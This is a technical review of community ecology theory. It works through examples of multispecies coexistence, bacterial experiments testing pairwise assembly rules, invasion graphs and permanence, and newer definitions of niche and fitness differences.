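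All three species can also coexist at an equilibrium where each has an abundance of 1/(1 + x + y), but this equilibrium is stable only if x + y is less than 2. Equivalently, 1 − x must be greater than y − 1, which means that a rare species must grow faster when the species it beats is dominant than it shrinks when the species that beats it is dominant.

With x = 0.7 and y = 1.5, a rare species grows at a rate of 0.3 when the species it beats is dominant and shrinks at 0.5 when the species that beats it is dominant. Scissors replace paper, rock replaces scissors and paper replaces rock, but the rare species start each cycle at lower abundances. Each spell of dominance eventually lasts about 1.7 times as long as the one before (0.5/0.3). No species reaches zero in the equations, but in a real population the rarest would soon fall below one individual.

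With x = 0.5 and y = 1.3, the equilibrium is stable and all three species persist. In both cases, each pair ends in exclusion, with the same winner in one case as in the other. Knowing the winner of each pair is therefore not enough to predict whether all three persist, and neither is knowing that every species can invade.

### Three species that each suffer most from their own kind

In both examples, some species harm a competitor more than they harm themselves. Barabás and colleagues show that three species can fail to coexist even when none of them does this. Many papers suggest that coexistence is then assured, which is true for two species without fitness differences.

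They space three species δ apart along a trait axis. The competition coefficient is exp(−δ⁴) between neighbours and exp(−(2δ)⁴) between the two outer species. Every species limits itself with strength 1, which is more than any competitor limits it. They then choose intrinsic growth rates that remove all fitness differences under Chesson's community-wide definition. The middle species needs a higher rate than the others because it has a competitor on both sides.

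At δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.94 between neighbours and 0.37 between the outer species. If the outer species have a growth rate of 1, the middle one needs 1.11. When the middle species is alone, its abundance is 1.11, and a rare outer species grows at 1 − 0.94 × 1.11, or about −0.05. When the two outer species are resident, each has an abundance of 0.73, and a rare middle species grows at 1.11 − 0.94 × 1.46, or about −0.26. A rare species therefore cannot invade in either case. Either the middle species occupies the axis alone or the outer two share it, depending on which established first. The same happens at every spacing below about 0.77.

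The calculation of A for this example has the same problem as the invasion test. The formula uses an outer species' invasion rate when the middle species and the other outer species are at equilibrium. At δ = 0.5, the resident outer species would have an abundance of −0.39 at that equilibrium, so the resident community can't exist. Replacing it with the middle species alone changes the invasion rate from −0.25 to −0.05. The sign never changes, so Barabás and colleagues are right that none of the species can invade, but the fitness differences are no longer zero.

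A more serious limit is that the result depends on how competition declines with distance. If the competition coefficient were exp(−δ²), the bell curve from MacArthur's model, A would be positive at every spacing. A turns negative only for curves with flatter tops, where a neighbour at a moderate distance competes almost as strongly as an identical species. The result therefore shows that strong self-limitation does not guarantee coexistence, but not how often self-limiting species fail to coexist.

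### Why removing one species from a hundred doesn't help

For two species, the invasion test is easier than analysing the pair directly, because it requires analysing only one resident species at a time. Much of that advantage disappears in larger communities. Testing 100 species requires analysing 100 resident communities of 99 species each. Barabás and colleagues note that a 99-species community is about as hard to analyse as the full one, so the test takes roughly 100 times as much work as analysing the 100-species model directly.

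This count also assumes that each group of 99 persists. In species-rich models, removing one species often causes others to die out, as happened with species 2 and 3 above. We then have to find which species survive, and 99 species have about 6 × 10²⁹ possible subsets. More than one set of survivors may be possible, as with species 2 and 3, and the invader may pass the invasion test against one set and fail it against another.

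Chesson often avoided the difficulty by assuming diffuse competition, in which all species limit themselves equally and every species has the same effect on every other. This makes any resident community easy to solve, so he could write down invasion rates for many species. Without such a simplification, users of the test need to track which groups of species can persist and which groups can follow them, as the repaired test based on invasion graphs does.

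### Predicting trios of bacteria from pairs

Barabás, May and their colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate a point, so experiments are needed to find out whether real communities behave this way. Bacteria suit these experiments because researchers can grow every pair and every trio from a small set of species.

Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, did this with eight species of soil bacteria, which make 28 pairs and 56 trios. They mixed the species, grew them for 48 hours, diluted the culture 1,500-fold into fresh medium containing two carbon sources, and repeated this for five cycles. They then plated the cultures and counted colonies of each species.

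Their prediction rule uses only the pairwise results. It predicts that a species survives if it coexists in pairs with all the other survivors, and goes extinct if any survivor excludes it. The rule predicted survival in the trios with about 90% accuracy. For sets of seven or all eight species, they reached similar accuracy only after adding the trio results.

In their supplementary tables, all three species survived in 13 trios, two survived in 35 and one survived in five. One trio had two possible outcomes, depending on the starting mixture, and another two gave different results in replicate cultures, probably because the bacteria evolved during the experiment. In the 53 trios with a single reproducible outcome, 114 of the 159 species survived, so guessing that every species survives would have been right about 72% of the time, which is a better baseline for the 90% than a coin toss. Friedman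 and colleagues also fitted a Lotka–Volterra model to the growth of single species and pairs, but it predicted the larger communities no better than the simple rule.

Later experiments give the rule mixed support. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* followed one trio across a range of dilution rates, which changed which species won each pairwise contest. The rule, extended to allow for priority effects, predicted every result except one extinction at the highest dilution described, 100,000-fold. In 2024, *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* tested the four species that could each dominate a six-species community. All six pairs had priority effects, in which the species that started at 99% excluded the other. This matched the four stable states of the full community.

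The rule did less well in *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, a 2025 experiment that added competing bacteria to cultures of yeast and *E. coli*. Pairwise results were inconsistent with 8 of the 36 three-species cultures, and the yeast persisted unexpectedly in all eight. This 22% error rate is for whole cultures, while Friedman and colleagues' 10% is probably for species, so the two aren't directly comparable. Indirect effects could produce this kind of error, because a competitor that harms yeast may be harmed even more by *E. coli*. Hogle (2025) collects further exceptions from bacterial communities of three and four species in *Violation of the pairwise assembly rule in 3 and 4-member communities*.

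The rule would also miss the coexistence of all three species in this section's first example. Species 2 excludes species 1 in pairwise competition, so the rule doesn't allow both to survive. The rule would be right only when the community ends up in its other stable state, with species 2 alone.

### Testing pairs from communities that already coexist

Chang, Bajić and colleagues, in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* (2023), started with 12 enrichment communities, which are mixtures of microbes grown together in the laboratory until their composition is stable. They isolated the members and ran hundreds of competitions between pairs from the same community. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Provides New Insights into Microbial Coexistence* (2023) reports that the communities had three to ten species and that most of the pairs failed to coexist.

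Alvaro Sánchez, one of the researchers, says in CNB-CSIC's *microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts* that the experiments rule out rock–paper–scissors competition, which allows three species to persist when every pair ends in exclusion. Exclusion was strongly hierarchical, and the most abundant species in the community also tended to win in pairs. Higgins, Friedman and colleagues, in *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy*, also found no intransitive loops among soil bacteria. Researchers have engineered such a loop with strains of *E. coli* in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, but these loops seem to be rare in the communities that people have tested.

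Indirect effects are another possible reason that pairwise results can mislead, and they don't require a rock–paper–scissors loop. In the example from Barabás and colleagues, species 1 persists alongside a competitor that excludes it when the two are alone. The three species don't form a loop, because species 1 and 3 coexist as a pair.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, 2026) asked whether indirect effects could explain this on a larger scale. They simulated Lotka–Volterra communities that started with 80 species and random competition coefficients, and looked at which species remained once the community was stable. When competition was strong and varied enough between species, most stable communities contained at least one pair that couldn't coexist in isolation. In a community of ten species, up to 60% of the pairs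 could be of this kind, close to the maximum of 60–70% in experiments. Most of these communities also had alternative stable states, as in the three-species example.

The random model did not fully match the experiments. In a random community, about a quarter of trios of mutually excluding species would be rock–paper–scissors loops, compared with 0–0.3% in the experiments that Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi cite. They got a closer match by adding a hierarchy, for instance by having all species compete for one resource while feeding on each other's waste products. The modelling makes indirect effects a plausible explanation for the bacterial results but doesn't confirm it, because several different mechanisms produced similar fractions of excluding pairs.

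Their analysis also explains why pairwise results become less informative in larger communities. In a Lotka–Volterra model, one can calculate a species' abundance by adding up the direct effects of its competitors, then the effects that pass through one other species, then two, and so on. This works only if the spectral radius of the matrix of interactions between species, roughly the factor by which each extra link multiplies the effects, is less than 1. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi call this number collectivity, and it is about 1.9 in the three-species example above.

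Above 1, we can infer little about one species' net effect on another in the community from its direct effect. In the simulated communities that contained excluding pairs, about half of the net effects between species were positive, even though most of these species were competitors. We can still calculate net effects from the whole matrix of coefficients, but small measurement errors can produce large errors in the result. When the coefficients had errors of about 10%, only about half of the sets of species predicted to coexist did so in moderately sensitive communities, and about 15% did in more sensitive ones.

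### Why the two experiments appear to disagree

Friedman and colleagues concluded that pairwise results predict community outcomes quite well, while Chang and colleagues found that most pairs of species from stable communities don't coexist on their own. Both can be right, because Friedman's group started with arbitrary sets of species and tested which would survive, whereas Chang's group started with the survivors and tested whether each pair could persist without the rest.

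We can therefore infer little about the second experiment from the accuracy in the first. Most of the trios lost at least one species, so much of the rule's success could come from predicting losses. An accuracy of 90% over 159 species leaves about 16 errors, and only 13 trios kept all their species. The rule could have been wrong about all 13 and still have reached 90%. There is no evidence that it was that bad, but a test like the one Chang and colleagues ran would have covered only the complete trios.

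Choosing stable communities also favours indirect effects, because species that couldn't persist had already disappeared, while any that persisted only because of the others would still be there. Such dependence should be rarer in trios that researchers assemble from a collection of isolates. Larger size also favours indirect effects, and some of the stable communities had up to ten members. Friedman and colleagues needed data on trios to predict sets of seven and eight species. A 2021 review, *Multi-Replicated Enrichment Communities as a Model System in Microbial Ecology*, likewise describes the rule's predictive value as declining as communities grow.

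Some of the difference may arise because pairwise tests remove a third species that supplies something the other two need, rather than because of competition. In *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners*, one strain of *E. coli* excluded another when the medium contained plenty of amino acids, but the two could coexist when both depended on a partner species. If members of the enrichment communities similarly relied on each other's waste products, growing two of them alone would change their food supply as well as their competitors.

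*Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* tested 55 pairs of bacteria in the guts of worms, and 41 of them coexisted, although none of the species was native to that gut. So bacteria with no history of living together in a habitat can coexist in pairs more often than bacteria from the same stable community. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different species and environments, but it suggests that the share of pairs that coexist depends heavily on the test conditions, and that a low share is weak evidence that a community's members are incompatible.

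## Invasion graphs: repairing the invasion test for many species

The invasion test cannot be applied when the species that remain after one is removed cannot coexist. In *Permanence via invasion graphs*, Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022) avoided this problem by testing invaders against every smaller community the species can form, not only those missing one species. In *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, Spaak and Schreiber (2023) turned the resulting theorem into a procedure for ecologists and published code for it.

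### Permanence

Both papers define coexistence as permanence. A community is permanent if, from any starting mixture that contains all its species, every species eventually stays above some fixed minimum abundance. The abundances may still oscillate or vary chaotically. Because the starting mixture can be very lopsided, a permanent community recovers from a disaster that leaves one species with very few individuals.

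By this strict definition, the trio in the example from Barabás and colleagues isn't permanent, because a mixture that starts with too much of species 2 ends with species 2 alone.

### Building the graph

The procedure starts by listing the subcommunities, which are the sets that lack at least one species and have an equilibrium at which every member has a positive abundance. The equilibrium doesn't have to be stable, and the empty community counts as a subcommunity. In a Lotka–Volterra model, finding the subcommunities only requires solving sets of linear equations. The procedure then calculates the invasion growth rate of every missing species into each subcommunity.

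We then draw an arrow from one subcommunity to another if every species gained in the move can invade the old subcommunity and no species lost in the move can invade the new one. Some arrows represent several species arriving together, because a sequence of joint invasions can also return to the subcommunity where it started.

For example, suppose three species each have an intrinsic growth rate of 1 and the following competition coefficients:

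| | Effect of species 1 | Effect of species 2 | Effect of species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On species 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On species 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| On species 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |

Species 1 can coexist with either of the others, but species 2 excludes species 3 when the two are alone. The older test therefore can't assess species 1, because its resident community would be species 2 and 3, and their equilibrium has abundances of 1.25 and −0.5. The other sets all exist, with these invasion growth rates:

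| Subcommunity | Abundances | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | resident | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | resident | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | resident |
| 1 and 2 | 0.83 and 0.33 | resident | resident | 0.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 and 0.75 | resident | 0.13 | resident |

The graph has ten arrows. Five lead from the empty community to each of the others. Species 1 alone leads to the pair 1 and 2 and to the pair 1 and 3. Species 2 alone leads to the pair 1 and 2, and species 3 alone leads to the pair 1 and 3. The last arrow runs from species 3 alone to species 2 alone, because species 2 can invade species 3 and species 3 can't return. No arrow runs from species 1 alone to species 2 alone, because species 1 would come back.

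Hofbauer and Schreiber prove that a community is permanent if its graph has no cycles and every subcommunity has at least one missing species that can invade it. A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. This graph has none, and every row of the table contains a positive rate, so the three-species community is permanent. Its equilibrium abundances are about 0.66, 0.26 and 0.42.

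The proof relies on what happens when some species are very rare. The others then behave almost as if the rare species were absent, so the community follows the arrows from one subcommunity towards another. If the arrows form no cycle, the community must eventually stop at some subcommunity. At least one missing species is increasing there, so the community moves away from extinction.

The converse also holds for models with reasonably smooth growth functions. If no missing species can invade some subcommunity, the full community isn't permanent. Suppose species 3 harms species 2 more, with a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Every pairwise contest has the same outcome, but species 2 now declines at a rate of 0.1 when it is introduced to the pair 1 and 3. That pair becomes an end state, meaning that it is permanent on its own and none of the other species can invade it.

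### Which subcommunities matter for a missing species

For each species i, the test only needs to cover the subcommunities that lack i and that no other missing species can invade. Hofbauer and Schreiber call these −i communities, and they are where the remaining species can end up after i disappears. If the graph has no cycles, the full community is permanent exactly when each species can invade all of its −i communities.

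In the example above, species 1 has just one −i community, species 2 alone, because species 2 excludes species 3 once species 1 is gone. Species 1 can invade species 2 at a rate of 0.5. For species 2 and 3, each species' −i community is the pair of its competitors, which they can invade at rates of 0.13 and 0.27. If the community loses species 1, it also loses species 3, which can return only after species 1 does. Brennan and Schreiber similarly use invasion growth rates in *Using Modern Coexistence Theory to Understand Community Disassembly* to identify when one extinction triggers others.

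Recovery can be less direct in larger communities. Hofbauer and Schreiber give a permanent community of five competitors in which removing species 1 also eliminates species 5. When species 1 returns, it displaces species 3 and 4, leaving only itself and species 2. Species 5, 3 and 4 then re-enter one at a time.

A positive invasion growth rate doesn't guarantee that the invader stays. In one of Spaak and Schreiber's examples, a predator enters a community of three competitors and feeds on two of them. The third competitor then excludes those two, and the predator starves.

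### When the graph contains a cycle

The standard example of a cycle is rock–paper–scissors competition, where arrows lead from each species on its own to the species that beats it. The two versions of this competition in the previous section have the same graph, and every subcommunity has an invader, but only one version persists.

If there is a cycle, we therefore also need the sizes of the invasion growth rates. In 1981 Josef Hofbauer showed that a community is permanent if we can give each species a positive weight such that the weighted sum of the invasion growth rates is positive at every subcommunity. In the symmetric rock–paper–scissors model, the two invasion growth rates into a single resident are 1 − x and 1 − y, so equal weights give a sum of 2 − x − y, which is positive exactly when May and Leonard's stability condition holds.

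In more complicated communities, suitable weights may not exist even though the species are permanent. Spaak and Schreiber conjecture that one can look for separate weights within each group of subcommunities linked by cycles, but nobody has proved it. They also have no general way to calculate niche and fitness differences for such communities.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Spaak and Schreiber found them in only one of many datasets, but nearly all of those datasets covered species at the bottom of the food chain. Spaak and Schreiber expect cycles to be more common when predators are included.

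We can sometimes tell whether a community is permanent even if its invasion graph has a cycle. The graph of the Barabás example has a cycle from species 1 and 3 to species 2 and 3, then to species 3 alone and back to species 1 and 3. We can still conclude that the trio isn't permanent, because neither species 1 nor species 3 can invade a community of only species 2.

### Predators and fluctuating environments

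Hofbauer and Schreiber also applied the theorem beyond Lotka–Volterra competitors, to two prey species that share a predator and have a priority effect between them. In earlier models, a predator with fixed preferences couldn't make such prey coexist, but a predator that switches to whichever prey is more common can. For this to happen, the ratio of its attack rate to its death rate has to exceed 1 + α, where α is the strength of competition between the prey.

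They also simulated three microbes competing for one resource in a chemostat, a culture vessel with continuous inflow and outflow. At a constant flow rate, the species that can survive on the least resource excludes the others. They varied the flow rate regularly around a mean of 0.4675 and built an invasion graph for each of several amplitudes. At an amplitude of 0.3, all three species persist. At 0.325, species 3 can no longer invade the other two, and at 0.275 species 2 can't. At 0.2, species 3 alone resists both competitors. Simulations of the full model lost the species that each graph predicted.

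The method applies only when the set of resident species determines whether a missing species can invade, regardless of how the residents' abundances behave. This is always true of Lotka–Volterra models, but in other models a predator and its prey can have both an unstable equilibrium and a regular oscillation. In a 1977 model by Richard McGehee and Robert Armstrong, a second predator can invade during the oscillation but not at the equilibrium, so its invasion growth rate has no single sign to enter in the graph.

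### Grassland plants and nectar yeasts

Spaak and Schreiber reanalysed two communities from earlier studies. One was a Lotka–Volterra model that Ilse Geijzendorffer and colleagues had fitted to six grassland plants. Its invasion graph has no cycles and a single end state, which contains every species except species 3. In pairs, species 4 excludes species 6, and species 6 excludes species 5, yet all three belong to the end state. A rule that requires survivors to coexist in pairs, like the one Friedman's group tested on soil bacteria, would have predicted that this community could not persist.

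The older test would have been inconclusive for this community, because removing species 1, 2 or 5 from the end state leaves four species that can live together, but removing species 4 or 6 doesn't. An earlier analysis by Spaak and others therefore left it out when calculating niche and fitness differences.

The graph also helps explain why species 4 and 6 are necessary. Without species 4, the community settles at species 1, 2 and 6, which species 5 can't invade. Species 5 can invade once species 4 is present, because species 4 greatly increases species 5's niche difference and only slightly increases its fitness difference. Without species 6, the community settles at species 1, 2 and 5, which species 4 can't invade. When species 6 returns, it displaces species 5, which allows species 4 to invade and then species 5 to return.

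Spaak and Schreiber calculated niche and fitness differences for species 1, 2 and 5, but not for species 4 and 6, which they treated as part of the surroundings. Species 1, 2 and 5 persist mainly because of large niche differences, and species 5 benefits on balance from its neighbours. They attribute the exclusion of species 3 to a small niche difference, not to weak competitive ability. Invasion graphs can be used to assess coexistence in the whole community, but Chesson's split into niche and fitness differences still explains only the species whose removal leaves a viable community. These results come from a fitted model, which they didn't check by growing the plants together.

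The new method added less for the second community, four species of yeast that live in flowers and compete for amino acids while the sugar concentration fluctuates. Andrew Letten and colleagues had already analysed these species in pairs in 2018. The graph confirmed their finding that only species 1 and 2 coexist, and did not change the explanation for it.

The difference concerns species 3 and 4. Letten's group had calculated how each would fare when invading species 1 alone or species 2 alone, but the relevant resident community contains both. Against the pair, fluctuations in the amino acids help the invaders and fluctuations in the sugar harm them by about the same amount, so the outcome is close to what it would be without fluctuations. Each contribution is roughly the average of the two values from the earlier analysis, so that analysis had missed little.

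### What the method costs

A community of S species has 2^S sets to examine, counting the empty set and the full community. A community of 10 species has 1,024 sets and up to 5,120 invasion growth rates. For 20 species, the number of rates can exceed 10 million. Each calculation is easy in a Lotka–Volterra model but may need a long simulation in a model with space or seasons.

Spaak and Schreiber describe a shortcut in which one simulates the community without species i until it settles, and then checks whether species i can invade what remains. The number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of species. However, the community may settle differently from different starting points, so a few simulations can miss some −i communities. Because the shortcut never builds the invasion graph, it also assumes that the graph has no cycles.

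The method also needs a fitted model. For 10 species, a Lotka–Volterra model has 100 competition coefficients and 10 intrinsic growth rates, and an error in any of them could reverse the sign of an invasion growth rate. In the Barabás example, species 3 declines at only 0.007 when invading species 2. Raising its intrinsic growth rate by 2%, from 0.42 to 0.43, would make its invasion growth rate positive, so species 2 alone would no longer resist invasion. The graph does not distinguish a rate of −0.007 from one of −0.5. Spaak and Schreiber suggest that experimenters might measure a graph directly for short-lived organisms, but concede that this could take even more work than calculating it.

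### Species that can't recover from rarity

Strong Allee effects, which make sparse populations shrink, cause two kinds of error in the older test, and the invasion graph corrects one of them. In a 2019 model by Michael Gil and colleagues, competing species watch each other for signs of predators. Each species can invade when the other is established, so both pass the older test. But if both are scarce at once, predators eliminate them. The graph includes the empty community, which neither species can invade, so it correctly shows that the pair isn't permanent.

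The other error remains. Competitors that coexist only if both start out common aren't permanent, and the graph contains no information about the state in which they coexist. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability*, for example, describes a model of two weakly interacting microbial species that grow faster at higher densities (an Allee effect). Either species can dominate, or the two can coexist, depending on the starting mixture. Weakening the Allee effect in both species could easily change the model to ordinary coexistence.

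Walker and Gilbert respond in *Allee Effects and Coexistence* by adding Allee effects to Chesson's framework. Their model describes an Allee effect by its strength at low density and by how quickly it fades as the population grows. They find that it changes both the fitness difference and the stabilizing difference, and that it can promote or limit diversity. In *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?*, Adler, Detto and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that the standard theory applies when Allee effects are too weak to make an invasion growth rate negative, and needs only slight changes when they are strong.

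That seems too optimistic, since Walker and Gilbert themselves say their model identifies a limit on the theory's predictions. Spaak and Schreiber accept that invasion growth rates can't reveal a coexistence state that species can't reach from rarity. They suggest looking for it with methods that study feasible equilibria directly, as the structural approach does.

### Does a higher invasion growth rate mean longer persistence?

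Permanence describes a model in which populations never quite reach zero, but real populations do go extinct. Ecologists often treat a higher invasion growth rate as a sign of safer coexistence. In 2020, Jayant Pande and colleagues argued that this inference is unreliable when the environment fluctuates strongly, because persistence time can fall while the invasion growth rate rises.

The lottery model shows how the two can come apart. At each step a fraction δ of the individuals die, and the species compete for the vacant places with odds that depend on the environment. In the version in *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020), a rare species multiplies by 1 − δ + δE at each step, where E is e^σ in good times and e^(−σ) in bad times. Let both be equally likely, and let δ be 0.5:

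| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in good times | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| Multiplier in bad times | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Invasion growth rate per generation | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chance of ever falling to a tenth of the starting abundance | 8–10% | 7–10% |

Stronger fluctuations almost quadruple the invasion growth rate, but they also make runs of bad luck more severe, so the risk of a tenfold decline hardly changes. It stays slightly under one in ten because the average of one divided by the multiplier is exactly 1 for any σ.

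Ellner, Snyder, Adler and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accept that persistence time and invasion growth rate can change in opposite directions, but reply that persistence time increases rapidly with system size only if the invasion growth rate is positive. In the lottery example, a species in a larger community has further to fall before it dies out, and its chance of falling to a thousandth of its starting abundance is only about one in a thousand. If its invasion growth rate were negative, the fall would be certain, and making the community ten times larger would only delay extinction by the time the species takes to shrink tenfold.

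Adler and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from this reply and a 2023 paper by Sebastian Schreiber and others. They say invasion growth rates are generally informative about persistence in large systems, where chance births and deaths matter little. Where random variation is strong, they think the time to extinction, or the probability of surviving to a given date, may be a better quantity to split into contributions from different mechanisms.

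The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pande's group objects to using the size of the invasion growth rate as a measure of safety, while the reply defends using its sign. An invasion graph without cycles uses only signs, so the objection weakens it less than it weakens comparisons of how strongly different mechanisms stabilize a community. But the graph doesn't estimate how long the species will last, and even a permanent community may soon lose a species when populations are small.

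## New definitions of niche and fitness differences for any number of species

Ecologists can use an invasion graph to determine whether a community persists, but not to explain why. Chesson's ρ and κ1/κ2 explain persistence only for two species in models resembling Lotka–Volterra competition. Spaak and De Laender (2020), in *Intuitive and broadly applicable definitions of niche and fitness differences*, proposed replacements that don't depend on a particular model and work for any number of species. Of the ten earlier definitions they counted, most applied to only one model, and several could not handle more than two species, or species that help each other.

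### Replacing competitors with a species' own kind

Spaak and De Laender first decided what values a niche difference should take. It should be 0 if a species suffers as much from an individual of another species as from one of its own, and 1 if other species have no effect on it. It should lie between 0 and 1 if other species harm it less than its own does, below 0 if they harm it more, and above 1 if they help it. Few earlier definitions met these requirements in the standard model of annual plants.

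Their measure compares three per capita growth rates. Two are the intrinsic growth rate and the invasion growth rate. The third is hypothetical: it is the rate at which the species would grow if individuals of its own kind took the place of all its competitors. Spaak and De Laender call it the no-niche growth rate. If N stands for the niche difference (and, in this section, not for abundance) and F for the fitness difference, the definitions are

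N = (invasion − no-niche) / (intrinsic − no-niche)

F = no-niche / intrinsic.

The denominator of N is the growth a species would lose to competitors of its own kind. The numerator is the part of that loss it avoids because its competitors belong to another species. F is the fraction of the intrinsic growth rate that would remain without a niche difference, so a higher F means a stronger competitor. F is negative if the species would decline in that case.

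Replacing one species with another requires an exchange rate, because one tree may use as much of a resource as ten small herbs. Spaak and De Laender call this rate the conversion factor. They find it by requiring that both species share the same proportion of their limiting factors, and that converting an individual into the other species and back leaves the number unchanged.

The two quantities combine into

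invasion / intrinsic = 1 − (1 − N)(1 − F).

A species that can grow alone and has N below 1 can therefore invade if

−F < N / (1 − N).

Each species has its own niche difference (N) and fitness difference (F). A species with an N of 1 or more can always invade, and the community can coexist only if every species meets the condition for invasion.

### The two-species example again

In the example from the first section, a12 is 0.8, a21 is 0.5 and both species limit themselves with strength 1. For Lotka–Volterra competitors, one individual of species 2 is equivalent to

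c12 = √( a12·a22 / (a21·a11) )

individuals of species 1, which here is √(0.8/0.5), or 1.26. Species 2 has an abundance of 1 when alone, so in the hypothetical community species 1 faces 1.26 of its own kind and loses 1.26 times its intrinsic growth rate. In the real one it loses only 0.8 times that rate. It avoids 0.46 of 1.26, so N is 0.37.

| | a12 = 0.8 | a12 = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| N, both species | 0.37 | 0.23 |
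| F, species 1 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| F, species 2 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Largest −F that allows invasion | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Outcome | both persist | species 2 alone |

N is exactly Chesson's 1 − ρ. F is 1 − κ2/κ1 for species 1 and 1 − κ1/κ2 for species 2, so the new condition is the old coexistence inequality in another form. (The general formula for F in the 2020 paper swaps a12 and a21, which would make species 1 the stronger competitor here. The slip does no harm in MacArthur's model, where the two are equal.)

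The new definitions also apply when one species benefits another. If species 2 benefits species 1 (a12 = −0.2) but species 1 harms species 2, Chesson's ρ is the square root of a negative number. The niche difference N is still a real number, above 1 for the species that benefits (1.32 for species 1) and below 1 for the species that is harmed (0.68 for species 2).

Experimenters can also measure the three growth rates directly, without fitting a model. Spaak and De Laender did this with two cyanobacteria from the Baltic Sea that have different pigments and so absorb different colours of light. They grew each species alone from a low density, alone from above its equilibrium density, and as an invader introduced at 5% of its own equilibrium density. For both species N lay between 0 and 1, and both could invade. The conversion factors also matched the total light each species absorbed, although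 the method uses no information about light. This was an easy test because earlier experiments had already found that such pigment differences allow coexistence.

The definitions don't remove the older difficulties. Changing almost any parameter still changes both N and F, as Spaak and De Laender acknowledge. Species with Allee effects may have several values of each, and nobody yet knows how to interpret them. The definitions also still require that the residents can coexist without the invader.

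### What happens to N and F as species are added

For more than two species, Spaak and De Laender convert each resident's abundance into an equivalent abundance of the invading species and add up the results. In the three-species example from the section on invasion graphs, species 2 invades a community of species 1 and 3, whose abundances are 0.63 and 0.75. One individual of species 1 is equivalent to 1.26 individuals of species 2, and one of species 3 is equivalent to 0.65. Together, the residents are equivalent to species 2 at an abundance of 1.27, which gives species 2 an N of 0.31 and an F of −0.27. Species 3 has an N of 0.42 and an F of −0.26. Species 1 has neither, because species 2 and 3 can't coexist without it.

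Spaak, Carpentier and De Laender (2021), in *Species richness increases fitness differences, but does not affect niche differences*, worked out how N and F in a community relate to their values in pairs. In a Lotka–Volterra community, a species' N is a weighted average of its pairwise niche differences. Species 2 has a niche difference of 0.37 with species 1 and 0.23 with species 3, so its N in the community is 0.31. But 1 − F is a weighted sum of the pairwise values, with each weight equal to a resident's abundance divided by the abundance it reaches alone. Species 2 has an F of −0.26 against species 1 and 0.35 against species 3. Against both together, its F is −0.27, which is worse than against either alone.

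An average has no reason to rise or fall as more species join, but a sum usually grows. Suppose that every species has the same intrinsic growth rate, limits itself with strength 1 and affects each of the others with strength 0.5:

| Number of species | N | F | Invasion rate as a fraction of intrinsic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
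| 10 | 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | −0.98 | 0.01 |

Spaak and colleagues conclude that growing fitness differences must at some point exceed the constant niche differences and so limit the number of species. The table doesn't quite support this. With N at 0.5, a species fails only if F falls to −1, which F approaches but never reaches. Adding identical species brings each one closer to exclusion but never excludes any of them. Exclusion also requires species to differ in competitive ability. With two species, one can have an intrinsic growth rate almost 50% below the other's and still invade, but with ten, a shortfall of just over 10% excludes it.

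Spaak and colleagues then simulated 2.16 million communities of two to six species, varying the strength and sign of the interactions, how many species interacted, and whether a third species could change the effect of one species on another. As richness increased, F became more negative in every setting. N stayed constant on average when interactions were weak, but approached 1 when they were strong. They attribute the rise in N to selection, because the method works only if the residents coexist, and large communities with strong interactions rarely do, so the communities left to analyse had weaker interactions.

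They also collected 33 published sets of competition coefficients, each covering three to nine species. Twenty-nine came from plants, two from phytoplankton, one from zooplankton and one from ciliates. Splitting each set into every possible subcommunity gave 2,544 communities, of which 2,296 had complete data. They could not calculate N and F for 1,376 of these, mostly because the residents could not coexist without the invader. In the remaining 920, N fell by only about 0.03 for each added species. F became more negative with richness in 32 of the 33 sets.

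This evidence is weaker than it might seem. The original researchers measured the coefficients in pairs, so the larger communities exist only in the model. In that model the averaging and summing rules are true by algebra, and the data can show only whether typical coefficients differ between larger and smaller sets. The subcommunities also overlap heavily, and about 60% dropped out for a reason related to the question. The result that N stays constant also depends on drawing species at random. In another of their models, species are packed evenly into a limited range of resources, so neighbours become more similar as species are added, and N declines.

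Surprisingly, in 95 communities, about 10% of those that Spaak and colleagues could analyse, a species persisted even though its N was negative. With two competitors, a negative N means that at least one of them can't invade. In a larger community, a species that suffers more from others than from its own kind can still invade if its F is high enough, provided the other species have positive values of N or are strong enough competitors.

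### Why the methods disagree

Ten definitions of niche and fitness differences existed by 2020, and thirteen methods by 2023. According to Spaak and colleagues, the methods that apply to many species all share the idea that larger niche differences favour coexistence and larger fitness differences hinder it, but they differ in the details. When Spaak and colleagues applied four of these methods to simulated competitors, Chesson's community-wide fitness differences responded to species richness as the fitness differences F did, but another method's niche differences did not behave like the niche differences N.

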